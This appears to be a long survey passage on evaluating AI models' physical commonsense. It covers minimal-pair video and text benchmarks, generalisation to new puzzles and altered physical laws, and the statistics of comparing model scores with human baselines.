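WinoGrande's crowd workers wrote sentences in pairs, modelled on earlier examples. In one such example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and in the twin sentence "it" is too small. Both sentences have the same two options, but the right answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so a model can't work it out from the options alone. This probably helps explain why Gopher scored only 50.8% on WinoGrande without the context. AFLite weakened this protection by filtering each sentence separately, and about a third of the remaining questions no longer have a twin.

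Twins like these are minimal pairs, two nearly identical items whose right answers differ. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduced MVP, a video benchmark built from such pairs. It has about 55,000 items from nine sources, including first-person video, recordings of robots and tests based on infant research. Each item has a partner with a similar video, the same question and the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. People scored 92.9%, the best openly available model of 2025 scored 40.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

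Scores for pairs look low beside ordinary accuracy, so it helps to convert one into the other. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the pairs and guesses between two answers on all the others. It guesses one video right half the time and both right a quarter of the time:

$$\text{single} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{paired} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A paired accuracy of 40.2% gives

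$$k = \frac{0.402 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{single} \approx 0.20 + \frac{0.80}{2} = 0.60$$

So the best model of 2025 may have answered only a fifth of the pairs correctly without guessing, and would have scored about 60% on single videos. A model that always gives the same answer is right about exactly one video in every pair, so it scores 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs. Paired accuracy well below 25% is therefore a sign of fixed answers, which single-video accuracy can't distinguish from guessing.

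Real models fall between the two. *TimeBlind*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of score for 600 pairs of videos that differ only in how something happens over time, such as a person shaking a cup or holding it still. The third column gives the formula's result for the single scores.

| Model | Single (%) | Paired, from the formula (%) | Paired, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
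| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| Molmo2 8B | 68.7 | 53.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 57.8 | 36.7 | 18.1 |

Every measured score is below the formula's, so the models gave the same answer to both videos more often than guessing would produce. The effect is largest for LLaVA-Video, which did worse on pairs than random guessing would. Molmo2 is the most useful comparison for MVP because its paired accuracy of 41.0% is close to the 40.2% of MVP's best model. Molmo2 scored 68.7% on single videos, so the estimate of 60% for MVP's best model may be too low. That model could have scored at most 70.1% on single videos, if it got exactly one video right in every pair it failed.

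### Results on pairs in 2026

Open models have improved only slightly on MVP, except those whose training targeted changes over time. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a range of models with the same prompts and 32 frames per video.

| Model | Paired accuracy on MVP (%) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B and 8B | 58.1 |
| PLM-8B | 49.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 32.3 |
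| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 23.1 |

V-JEPA-LM connects one of Meta's V-JEPA video models to a language model. Kim and colleagues added about 509,000 training items made by altering existing videos. For example, reversing a clip of someone closing a rice cooker makes it show someone opening one, which changes the answer but leaves the kitchen the same. Other clips are sped up, slowed down or mirrored.

Ordinary training on captions and questions was not enough, because the system's answers didn't depend on the speed information already in its video model's representations. When the system was trained without the altered clips, a simple probe could read relative speed from those representations 86.7% of the time, but the complete system answered the same speed questions correctly only 33.7% of the time, about chance with three options. It gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version 89% of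 the time. When trained with the altered clips, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly.

V-JEPA-LM's lead on MVP is harder to interpret. About 66,000 of its added training items were simulated clips with questions about whether an event was possible, and MVP includes similar questions. Part of the gain may come from training on those clips. Kim and colleagues also tested only open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models would perform. Anyone adding a newer score should state which items it covers, since Meta FAIR's leaderboard uses a "mini" split of about 5,000.

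Punzo and colleagues' figure of 95.0% for V-JEPA also comes from MVP, but it isn't comparable with the other MVP results. They kept only 4,943 pairs with yes-or-no questions about plausibility, removed the questions and trained the probe on 2,965 of those pairs.

Pairs that depend on a hidden property are even harder. In Physion++, two scenes in a pair reach the same arrangement of objects, but a property such as friction differs, so only one ends in contact. A system has to work out the property from what happened earlier. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that turns a video into an executable simulation. The system was right on 59.6% of single scenes but only 27.1% of pairs, compared with 22.4% of pairs for GPT-5.5 and 22.9% for random guessing. The formula gives 39% of pairs for a system with that single-scene score, so much of the single-scene score must come from pairs in which the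 system gave both scenes the same outcome.

### Pairs for video generators, with a control

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *The Flip Test* for models that generate a video from a first frame. It contains 300 pairs of nearly identical frames with opposite outcomes. For example, a box may overhang a table edge by slightly too little to fall in one frame and just far enough to fall in the other. The test uses two Gemini models to identify what happens in each generated video.

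The best of 11 generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 18.3% of pairs right, averaged over real and simulated scenes. Luo and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but their scoring makes the comparison unfair. A video counts as wrong if its outcome is unclear or the two judges disagree. If that happened in a fifth of the videos, a generator that otherwise picked outcomes at random would score

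$$(0.8 \times 0.5)^2 = 0.16$$

The simulated scenes are stronger evidence. No generator scored above 5.3% on them, and unclear videos could explain such low scores only if more than half of the videos were unclear. More likely, the generators usually showed the same outcome for both frames.

A model might answer the two scenes in a pair differently because it reacts to any small change. Luo and colleagues therefore added a control for the simulated scenes. They moved the object in three equal steps, of which only the middle one changes the outcome. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others. For the video generators, the two rates differed by at most seven percentage points, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

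Putting the correct outcome in the prompt raised the best generator's score from 18.3% to 73.7%, so most of its failures came from not predicting what would happen rather than from being unable to draw it. How far these are failures of commonsense depends on the pair. Some boxes are obviously too far over the edge, but in the closest cases even someone who understands tipping perfectly would want to measure. Dataset builders should report results for the obvious and close cases separately.

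More generally, minimal pairs stop a model from exploiting cues that both items share, but not cues that change with the answer. The plausibility pairs that Punzo and colleagues took from MVP include 172 from the original IntPhys, whose impossible clips contain the faint change in noise described earlier. A model that detected only this change would get both clips in such a pair right.

### Changing the wording

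The two videos in an MVP pair share one question, so a model can't gain by relying on a particular word in it. But the result may still depend on the wording. Dataset builders can test this by rephrasing the question and counting the item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. This stricter scoring lowered model scores on CausalVQA by 10 to 12 points.

The order of the options can also change a model's answers. Song and colleagues put the options in eight different orders for Qwen3-VL-8B, and on the typical benchmark its answer changed for 37% of items. Its accuracy varied by only five points between orders, because gains on some items offset losses on others. A filter based on one answer per item from this model would have kept different items if the options had been in another order.

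For a stricter test, Li and colleagues ask two opposite questions about each pair of TimeBlind videos, such as whether a girl gradually speeds up and whether she gradually slows down. Gemini 3 Pro answered both questions correctly for 66.0% of videos, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 38.5%. All 22 models did better at answering opposite questions about one video than at answering one question about two different videos, so they were more sensitive to changes in the text than to changes in the video. Guessing would get all four answers for a pair right 6.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro got all four right for 48.2% of pairs, and people did so for 98.2%.

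*Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) similarly controls for wording. Alongside its physics questions, it includes a neutrally worded version generated from a template, so evaluators can see how much a score depends on the phrasing.

### TRIP: asking for the conflict as well as the answer

Filters and pairs make it harder to get the right answer for the wrong reason. TRIP, the dataset of five-sentence household stories, also checks the reason. In one of its items, Ann sits down, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In one version of the story she then writes in the book, and in the other she hears the telephone ring. A system has to do three things:

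1. Choose the plausible story, which is the one where Ann writes.
2. Name the two sentences that conflict in the other story, which are the unplugging and the ringing.
3. Give the physical states behind the conflict. Unplugging the telephone leaves it without power, and it needs power to ring.

Storks and colleagues required every replacement sentence to be plausible by itself. This ruled out sentences like "Tom ate the spoon", which a model could reject without reading the rest of the story. To make the third step checkable, they chose 20 physical attributes, such as whether an object is solid, powered or in pieces, and labelled their values before and after each sentence. The 2,147 stories needed about 36,600 labels, or 17 per story.

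Each system gets three scores. Accuracy counts the items where the system chose the right story, consistency also requires it to identify the right pair of sentences, and verifiability requires the right physical states as well. In 2021, the fine-tuned models reached up to 78% accuracy but no more than 11% verifiability. A system with both scores would have justified only about one in seven of its right answers.

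These systems estimated how strongly each sentence conflicted with the rest of its story, added up the estimates, and chose the story with the lower total. They could therefore choose the right story even when they misidentified the conflicting sentences.

Later models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In the Basque test described earlier, both models judged more than 80% of the standard Basque stories correctly but got all three steps right on fewer than a third. They judged one story at a time instead of choosing between two, so the rise from 11% is only a rough sign of progress.

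Part of the fall would happen in any test with several steps. A model that was right 90% of the time at each of three independent steps would complete all three only 73% of the time. Some stories also contain more than one pair of conflicting sentences, so a model may understand why the telephone can't ring without choosing the annotators' label. These effects are too small to account for a fall from 78% to 11%, but a builder should measure them by having people do the same three steps. TRIP can detect an answer without valid support, but it can't prove that a correct explanation played any part in the model's choice.

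### Locating the event in a video

*Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* requires a system to identify what happened in a video and to say when and where it happened, which is the equivalent of naming the conflicting sentences in a text. It covers gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction and changes of state.

An evaluator can score a model's timing with an overlap measure like the one in Physics-IQ. If a glass breaks between the fourth and sixth seconds and a model answers "third to fifth", the two intervals share one of the three seconds they cover together, which gives an overlap of 33%. The same calculation works for the area of a box drawn around the glass. The evaluator has to decide how much overlap is enough, and a strict limit will fail models that detected the event but got its start time slightly wrong.

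A model can score well on ordinary multiple-choice questions without giving such evidence. In Song and colleagues' audit, models that received a single continuous tenth of each video kept a median 78% of their full-video accuracy across 51 benchmarks. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, but the relevant event must often have been in the part they didn't receive. Xu and Cai's localised surprise score offers a similar check for models that can't state a location in words.

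Asking for a location can also help explain why a model fails, because it might reason correctly about the wrong object. In Physion++, brief red and yellow marks at the end of a clip show which two objects the question is about. *PhysMind* tests whether models lose track of these objects by adding coloured overlays that follow both throughout the clip. Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly overall, and by 28 points on pairs in one type of friction scene. The overall single-scene scores of three other models changed by 0, −1.0 and −1.6 points, so losing track of the objects was probably not their main problem.

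## Testing whether the ability carries over to new cases

Dataset builders often make a test split by setting aside a random sample of their items. The test items therefore come from the same writers and prompts as the training items, and reflect the same writing habits. In PIQA, a model that has learned how the workers write the wrong solution, or "trick", can use that pattern on items it has never seen. A good score on such a split shows that the model has done more than memorise the training items, but not that it could answer questions written by other people.

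### Training on one dataset, testing on another

Testing a model on a dataset built by different people is one way to vary the question writers and their habits. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, argue that a model with commonsense should not perform much worse on independent commonsense datasets than on the one it was trained on, whichever that is.

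They had tested this earlier. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on one of five multiple-choice datasets and tested it on the others. Besides PIQA and Social IQa, they used aNLI (what explains two observations), HellaSwag (what happens next in a scene) and CycIC (general knowledge with some logic). They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy that RoBERTa reached with the right training:

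$$PL = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{in}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{in}}}$$

As with the scores on shuffled frames, a model can keep part of its accuracy by guessing, so the last column of the table is calculated after subtracting chance accuracy from both scores.

| Test dataset | Options | Trained on the same dataset (%) | Trained on PIQA (%) | Loss (%) | Loss above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
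| aNLI | 2 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 17 | 44 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 83.5 | 56.4 | 32 | 46 |
| Social IQa | 3 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 34 | 59 |
| CycIC | usually 5 | 81.1 | 37.1 | 54 | 72 |

In the other direction, RoBERTa scored 75.6% on PIQA after training on PIQA and between 62.8% and 70.2% after training on one of the other datasets. The lower scores may not reflect any transfer, because the 417-million-parameter relative of Gopher, which is about the same size as RoBERTa, scored 70.9% on PIQA with no commonsense training.

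It is also unclear how much physical knowledge the PIQA training added. On 107 PIQA items, all four models trained on other datasets chose a different answer from the PIQA-trained model, and they were right on 55 and wrong on 52. The taco item was one of the 52, and all four chose the answer that puts the filling "onto" the shell.

One explanation comes from Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, who found in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning teaches a model the structure of a task as well as its content, and that the model overfits. Training on several datasets can still be useful. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports that Unicorn achieved its high PIQA score after such training, but the model had also trained on PIQA's items. Earlier training may help a model learn a new dataset without preparing it to answer that dataset's questions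 before it has trained on them.

Shen (2024) noted in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* that nobody on the project had yet checked whether the finding held for GPT models. Evaluators now usually test large models without fine-tuning, so this loss matters less than it did in 2020.

### What can be new about an item

Testing a model on a different dataset changes the authors, topic, format and number of options at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it. Dataset builders can learn more by changing one thing at a time.

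| What is new | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A teapot falls, after training on eggs and bottles | The system learned which objects break, but not what makes them breakable |
| Combination of known objects | A jar and a bar, familiar separately, are in the same scene | It can't combine what it knows about each |
| Context | A monitor is inside a key box | It answers from what is usually true |
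| Physical rule | A ball hits another and keeps all its speed | It can't learn the rule from examples, or doesn't trust them |
| Scene complexity | There are five boxes to move instead of three | It has trouble with perception, memory or planning, and may still know the rule |

These changes are hard to keep apart in practice. IntPhys and IntPhys 2, for example, differ in more than the complexity of their scenes.

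### PHYRE: known puzzles and new ones

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) built two levels of novelty into the ball-placing puzzles mentioned earlier. A typical goal is to make a green ball touch a blue wall for at least three seconds. The system places one ball in the easier tier of puzzles and two in the harder tier, and has up to 100 attempts at each puzzle.

Each tier has 25 templates with 100 puzzles each. Puzzles from the same template share a goal but start with the objects in different positions. In the easier test, the system trains on some puzzles from every template and then has to solve the rest. In the harder test, it trains on 20 templates and has to solve puzzles from the other five.

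The score, called AUCCESS, rewards solving puzzles in few attempts. If *s*ₖ is the percentage of puzzles solved within *k* attempts, then

$$\text{AUCCESS} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = \log(k+1) - \log k$$

A system that solved every puzzle on its first attempt would score 100, and one that always needed ten attempts would score about 50. The best system was a neural network that predicted whether an attempt would succeed, given the scene and a proposed ball.

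| System | One ball, known templates | One ball, new templates | Two balls, known templates | Two balls, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempts | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Neural network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Neural network that keeps learning during the test | | 56.2 | | 39.6 |

Random attempts did about as well on new templates as on known ones, so the new puzzles weren't inherently much harder. The network's score fell by more than half because its training had prepared it for particular puzzles. The version that kept learning did better, but each new template was no longer entirely new to it after the first few puzzles.

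According to Melnik and colleagues, a later system raised the two-ball score to 77 on known templates but only to 24 on new ones. Testing only on known templates would have shown a nine-point gain, but not that almost none of it carried over.

It is harder to say what the systems lacked. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) points out that a new PHYRE template may require a physical rule that never came up in training. Failure on such a template doesn't show that a system can't generalise, because it had no chance to learn the rule. PHYRE also requires precision. Bakhtin and colleagues ensured that each puzzle has a solution that still works when the ball moves by half a pixel, but a system that chose the right approach could easily misplace the ball by more than that. They compared the systems with random attempts, not with people, who might also need several tries.

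The distinction between known and new templates does not apply to models that were not trained on PHYRE. *DeepPHY* (2025) therefore combines the two test sets into one set of 1,000 puzzles when testing models that take images and text.

### Balls outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls, to avoid doubts about what the generators had learned from earlier training. The balls moved at a constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to produce the rest. A program measured how far the speeds in the generated video were from the correct ones.

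A generator with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos of constant motion, had an average error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range and 0.427 for those outside it. The measuring program alone accounts for about 0.010 of the error within the range. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller generator, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

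A model can do well on some cases outside its training data. Kang and colleagues trained a generator on collisions but left out blocks of speed combinations. The generator did well on missing combinations surrounded by ones it had trained on, and badly on combinations outside the range of its training data. A random split would test only the easier, surrounded kind.

The errors suggest that the generators were copying similar training videos. One trained only on fast balls made slow balls speed up. When its training also included mirrored videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. It made this kind of change in all 1,400 tests.

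Video generation models did better with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used PHYRE's simulator to make scenes that each contained four of eight kinds of object, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically implausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible, known combinations (%) | Implausible, new combinations (%) |
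|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 67 |
| 30 | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 2 | 10 |

The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pair of objects, so seeing each pair interact was not enough. The larger sets also had more videos, up to six million compared with 600,000, but scores on known combinations barely changed, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. The human judgements are also limited, because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome, and nobody asked people to predict the outcomes.

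Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone will not lead video generators to physical laws. This is a broad conclusion to draw from generators with at most 456 million parameters, trained only on simple shapes. The generators' design may also matter, because they processed all the frames of a video together. *ViDecide* (2026) compares this approach with generating one frame at a time. It tests both on puzzles larger than any in training, such as pushing four or five boxes into place after training on at most three. Generators that processed all frames together solved almost none of these puzzles, while those that worked frame by frame solved 32% to 51%, and further training raised this to 38% to 74%. The puzzles have fixed rules and do not test physics, but the results show that video models can solve some problems beyond their training range.

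The survey *World Models* (2026) describes current generators as capturing regularities associated with physical behaviour without enforcing physical laws. That is not a serious failing in a test of commonsense, because people also get physical laws wrong, like the students who drew a ball curving after it left a tube. A slow ball that turns round for no reason is a more serious failure, because it contradicts what anyone would expect.

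### A context that reverses the usual sizes

A person told that a house is inside a light bulb can infer that the bulb is bigger than the house. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, tested whether language models can do the same. They wrote 139 templates around verb phrases that imply a size relation, then used a program to fill them with nouns, producing 1,112 sentences. Some sentences fit the objects' usual relative sizes ("A key box contains a key"), and others reverse them ("A key box contains a monitor"). The model has to say which object is bigger in the situation described.

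| | Usual order (%) | Reversed order (%) | No context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85.6 | 41.5 | 76.4 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 72.0 | 34.6 | 70.1 |
| BERT-Large | 50.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| People | 81.4 | 79.8 | 79.1 |

BERT-Large did better than GPT-3 on the reversed sentences only because it was guessing. A fairer measure is the sum of the first two columns, the scores on ordinary and reversed sentences. A model that ignores the context and always picks the object that is usually bigger will be right on the ordinary sentences as often as it is wrong on the reversed ones, so its two scores should add up to about 100. GPT-3's scores add up to 127 and people's to 161.

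GPT-3 got most of its advantage from prepositions. In sentences with "in" or "into", its two scores were 94.0% and 56.7%, a total of 151. In the other sentences, where only the verb indicated the size relation, they were 78.8% and 29.6%, a total of 108. GPT-3 was therefore almost ignoring the context unless a preposition indicated the answer. A dataset in which every reversed sentence contained "in" would have made it look much better at reasoning about unusual situations.

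Five crowd workers answered each question, and reversing the order of sizes lowered their scores by less than two points. However, they disagreed with the answer key on about a fifth of the questions of each kind. Some of the sentences, such as "A desk is covered by a handkerchief", are hard to picture, and a reader might reasonably imagine a normal handkerchief lying on a normal desk.

### Learning an altered law from examples

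Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, changed the laws of physics in simulated videos, because models are unlikely to have been trained on videos of impossible collisions. In each InPhyRe item, the model receives the first frame of a video, a question with four options about the outcome of a collision, and a few example videos that follow the same altered law, usually with their questions and answers.

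The table shows results for two commercial models, which had two examples per item.

| Altered law | Gemini 2 Flash (%) | GPT-4.1 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A moving object hits an equally heavy one and keeps its speed | 70.8 | 5.1 |
| An object gains speed along the wall it hits | 98.2 | 31.6 |
| Objects spin after a head-on collision | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| An object takes on the colour and shape of the one it hits | 98.3 | 52.4 |
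| Only red objects break the usual law of momentum | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| Only red objects pass through others | 10.7 | 6.6 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 74.1% on ordinary versions of the collision in the first row, so the altered law lowered its score by 69 points. Sreekumar and Boddeti say that the commercial models failed on everything except the spinning objects, but Gemini also scored high on other cases.

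But the high scores may not mean much, because in the first four rows the same law applies to every object, so a model can often succeed by repeating the example answers. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested this on 13 open models, giving them three examples per item. When they replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the text, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of cases. Keeping the videos but removing the examples' questions and answers lowered accuracy for almost all the models, in some cases to nearly zero, and adding more examples without text did not help.

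The same shortcut casts doubt on the results for ordinary physics. LLaVA-OneVision scored 4.5% on ordinary collisions with a wall with no examples and 99.4% with three. The model more likely copied the answer than learned from three clips how objects bounce. The laws that apply only to red objects are a better test, because the right answer depends on the object's colour. On these laws, both commercial models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have favoured particular wrong answers.

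Ten people also took the test, watching example videos without any text and then answering one question for each law. They scored above 90% on many of the laws but had more trouble with the red objects and the changes of colour and shape. Ten answers per law are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If three-quarters of all people could answer a question, a random group of ten would still all get it right about 6% of the time.

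### Stored patterns or a sensible prior

Sreekumar and Boddeti suspect that the models treat physical laws as fixed rules that every object obeys. A defender of the models could call this sensible, because momentum has been conserved in every real collision and two odd clips are more likely to be faulty than to reveal a new law. Similarly, someone who reads about a monitor in a key box might suspect a typing error.

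How well this defence works depends on how strong the prior belief is. Suppose a system initially assigns ordinary physics 1,000 times the probability of a certain altered law, and each example is 100 times more likely under the altered law. Two examples then multiply the odds by 10,000, making the altered law ten times more likely than ordinary physics. A strong prior alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring clear examples, although doubts about whether the examples are genuine could.

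People presumably share the prior, so their performance is the best check on whether it excuses the models' errors. In Kondo and colleagues' test, people easily set it aside, so it is a weak excuse for GPT-3. In InPhyRe, people mostly did so from video alone. The excuse is more plausible for the laws about red objects, which people also found harder. But caution about the evidence doesn't fully explain the open models' failures on those laws. Prompts that guided these models through the reasoning, which only someone who already knows the altered law can write, generally helped with the other laws but not with the ones about red objects.

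Real accidents raise the same question without breaking any physical laws. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of things going wrong, such as a child stumbling while running, and cut each one at the point where the accident became unavoidable. Video generators continuing the clips tended to steer them back to a routine outcome. They came closer to what happened when they also received a text forecast from a language model that had seen only the same opening. The forecasts show that at least some of the warning signs were visible, although expecting a routine outcome is usually sensible because most running children don't fall.

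For newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, results on ordinary physics are easier to find than results on altered physical laws. Mak and colleagues asked models about balance, levers and inertia in real and simulated scenes.

| Model | Centre of mass (%) | Levers (%) | Inertia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 57.1 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 54.8 | 65.0 |

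Both reasoning models beat GPT-4o on all three topics, but neither was the best on every topic. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 questions per topic, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. Larger models aren't necessarily better at such questions. In *Principia* (2026), which tests physical relations such as whether a ball dropped from higher up bounces higher, larger Gemini and Qwen models did no better than smaller ones.

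To find out why a model fails on an altered law, a builder could give it each item in three versions: with examples only, with a warning that the usual physics may not apply, and with the new law stated. If the warning is enough to fix the errors, the model was reasonably assuming the usual physics. If the model succeeds only when told the law, it couldn't work the law out from the examples. If it fails even then, it can't apply a law it has been told. People should answer all three versions as well, since an item that most of them get wrong is a poor test of commonsense.

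## Reading a score and comparing it with people

Baidu's model scored 96.0% on PIQA, and PIQA's human workers scored 94.9%. A developer with such a result might announce that its model has reached human level on physical commonsense. Before accepting that claim, a reader should check whether the gap could be due to chance, who the people were, and how the evaluator asked the questions. Even a sound PIQA score may be weak evidence of how well a model does on other tasks.

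### How much of a score is chance

The items in a test are a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A range of about two standard errors on either side of the score gives a 95% interval.

| Items | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
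|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0 | 3.0 | 84.1–95.9 |
| 1,838 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 78.2–81.8 |
| 1,838 | 94.9 | 0.5 | 93.9–95.9 |
| 1,838 | 96.0 | 0.5 | 95.1–96.9 |

Some graphs show narrower ranges. The error bars in *Global PIQA*, for example, cover only one standard error, so a reader has to double them.

The last two rows are the scores from the announcement, assuming that both come from PIQA's 1,838 development items. Their intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the model and the people answered the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for such a paired comparison:

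$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is 1 if only the model got item *i* right, −1 if only the people did, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. Their average, *d̄*, is the gap between the two scores. The model missed about 74 items and the people about 94, but nobody has published how many items both missed. The table shows the calculation for two possible overlaps.

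| Missed by both | Missed only by people | Missed only by the model | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 34 | 14 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The gap is 1.5 standard errors in the first case, which could easily be chance, but almost three in the second, which is hard to explain by chance. The second case is more plausible because an item with a wrong answer key would count against both. Evaluators should publish item-by-item results, since only those can show which case is right.

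The simple formula also assumes that the items are unrelated, whereas many datasets have several items from the same template or scene. With *s*ᵢ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected version is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\sum_{\substack{j \in c \\ j \neq i}}(s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})}$$

where *c* runs over the groups of related items. The added term is positive when a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong. EWoK has five versions of each template. If a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the simple one.

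Published standard errors often leave out such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the 0.9 points in the table, the true standard error would be between 1.6 and 2.3 points. Even a correct standard error doesn't account for wrong answer keys or leaked items, because a new sample collected in the same way would have the same faults.

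### Who the people were

A human baseline is the accuracy of a particular group of people tested in a particular way. PIQA and IntPhys 2 tested people quite differently, and some of their procedural choices favour people while others favour models.

| Choice | Dataset | Which score it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Only workers who scored at least 90% on a qualification test took part | PIQA | People's |
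| The builders removed items on which workers disagreed | PIQA | People's |
| The first models trained on 16,000 items from the same writers | PIQA | Models' |
| The human score is a majority vote | Both | People's |
| People watched ten plausible videos first | IntPhys 2 | People's |
| Each person saw all four videos of a scene | IntPhys 2 | People's |
| The main results show each model's best run out of about a dozen | IntPhys 2 | Models' |
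| Prediction models compared two videos, while people judged one at a time | IntPhys 2 | Models' |

Bordes and colleagues showed people all four videos so that their ratings would be consistent. Seeing all four also let them remember one version while judging another, which the multimodal models could not do.

The effect of a majority vote can be large. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

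$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three people are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. The 96.4% human score on IntPhys 2's main split, also a majority vote, could therefore come from people who were each right only about 89% of the time. The real individual figure is probably between 89% and 96.4%, because several people tend to get the same confusing videos wrong. GPT-6 Astra's 77.4% is 19 points below the vote but might be only 11 or 12 below a typical person.

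Taking the best of several runs raises a model's score. A model that guessed on IntPhys 2's 506 pairs would average 50%, but the best of 12 independent attempts would average about 53.6%, almost the same as V-JEPA's reported 53.75%. Runs of one model with different settings aren't fully independent, so the real increase is smaller. Bordes and colleagues avoided this problem on the held-out split by running each model only once, with the settings that had worked best on the main split.

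Most of the choices made in measuring the human score on PIQA favour people. A model that scores 96.0% without fine-tuning has therefore probably matched the answer key more often than a typical worker would, provided the items weren't in its training data. Bisk and colleagues used a vote among selected workers, which is a sensible way to show that the questions are answerable but less suitable for estimating an ordinary person's score.

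### What the people saw

Few dataset builders describe their human tests this fully. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

They then tested how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question cut to two options. Participants saw the picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and read the question either before the picture or only after it. The table shows the online participants' average accuracy.

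| | Question only after the picture (%) | Question before the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Picture shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8 | 81.0 |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people under the hardest condition, but only six did under the easiest. For the seven models whose result changed, a developer's claim of human-level performance would therefore depend on the condition used, which most papers don't report.

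An 80-millisecond glimpse is too extreme for a normal baseline, but even the easiest condition gave very different results from some published baselines. On V*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* scored only 60.6%, where guessing would score 50%. They couldn't zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and take their time, as models in effect do, and letting them zoom in when details matter.

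### Equal scores with different mistakes

A model and a group of people can have the same score and still be good at different things. Physion, the predecessor of Physion++, tests predictions of whether two objects in a simulated scene will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on V-JEPA 2's representations, using about 8,000 labelled clips. The probes averaged 73.2% on 1,200 test videos, compared with 74.2% for people.

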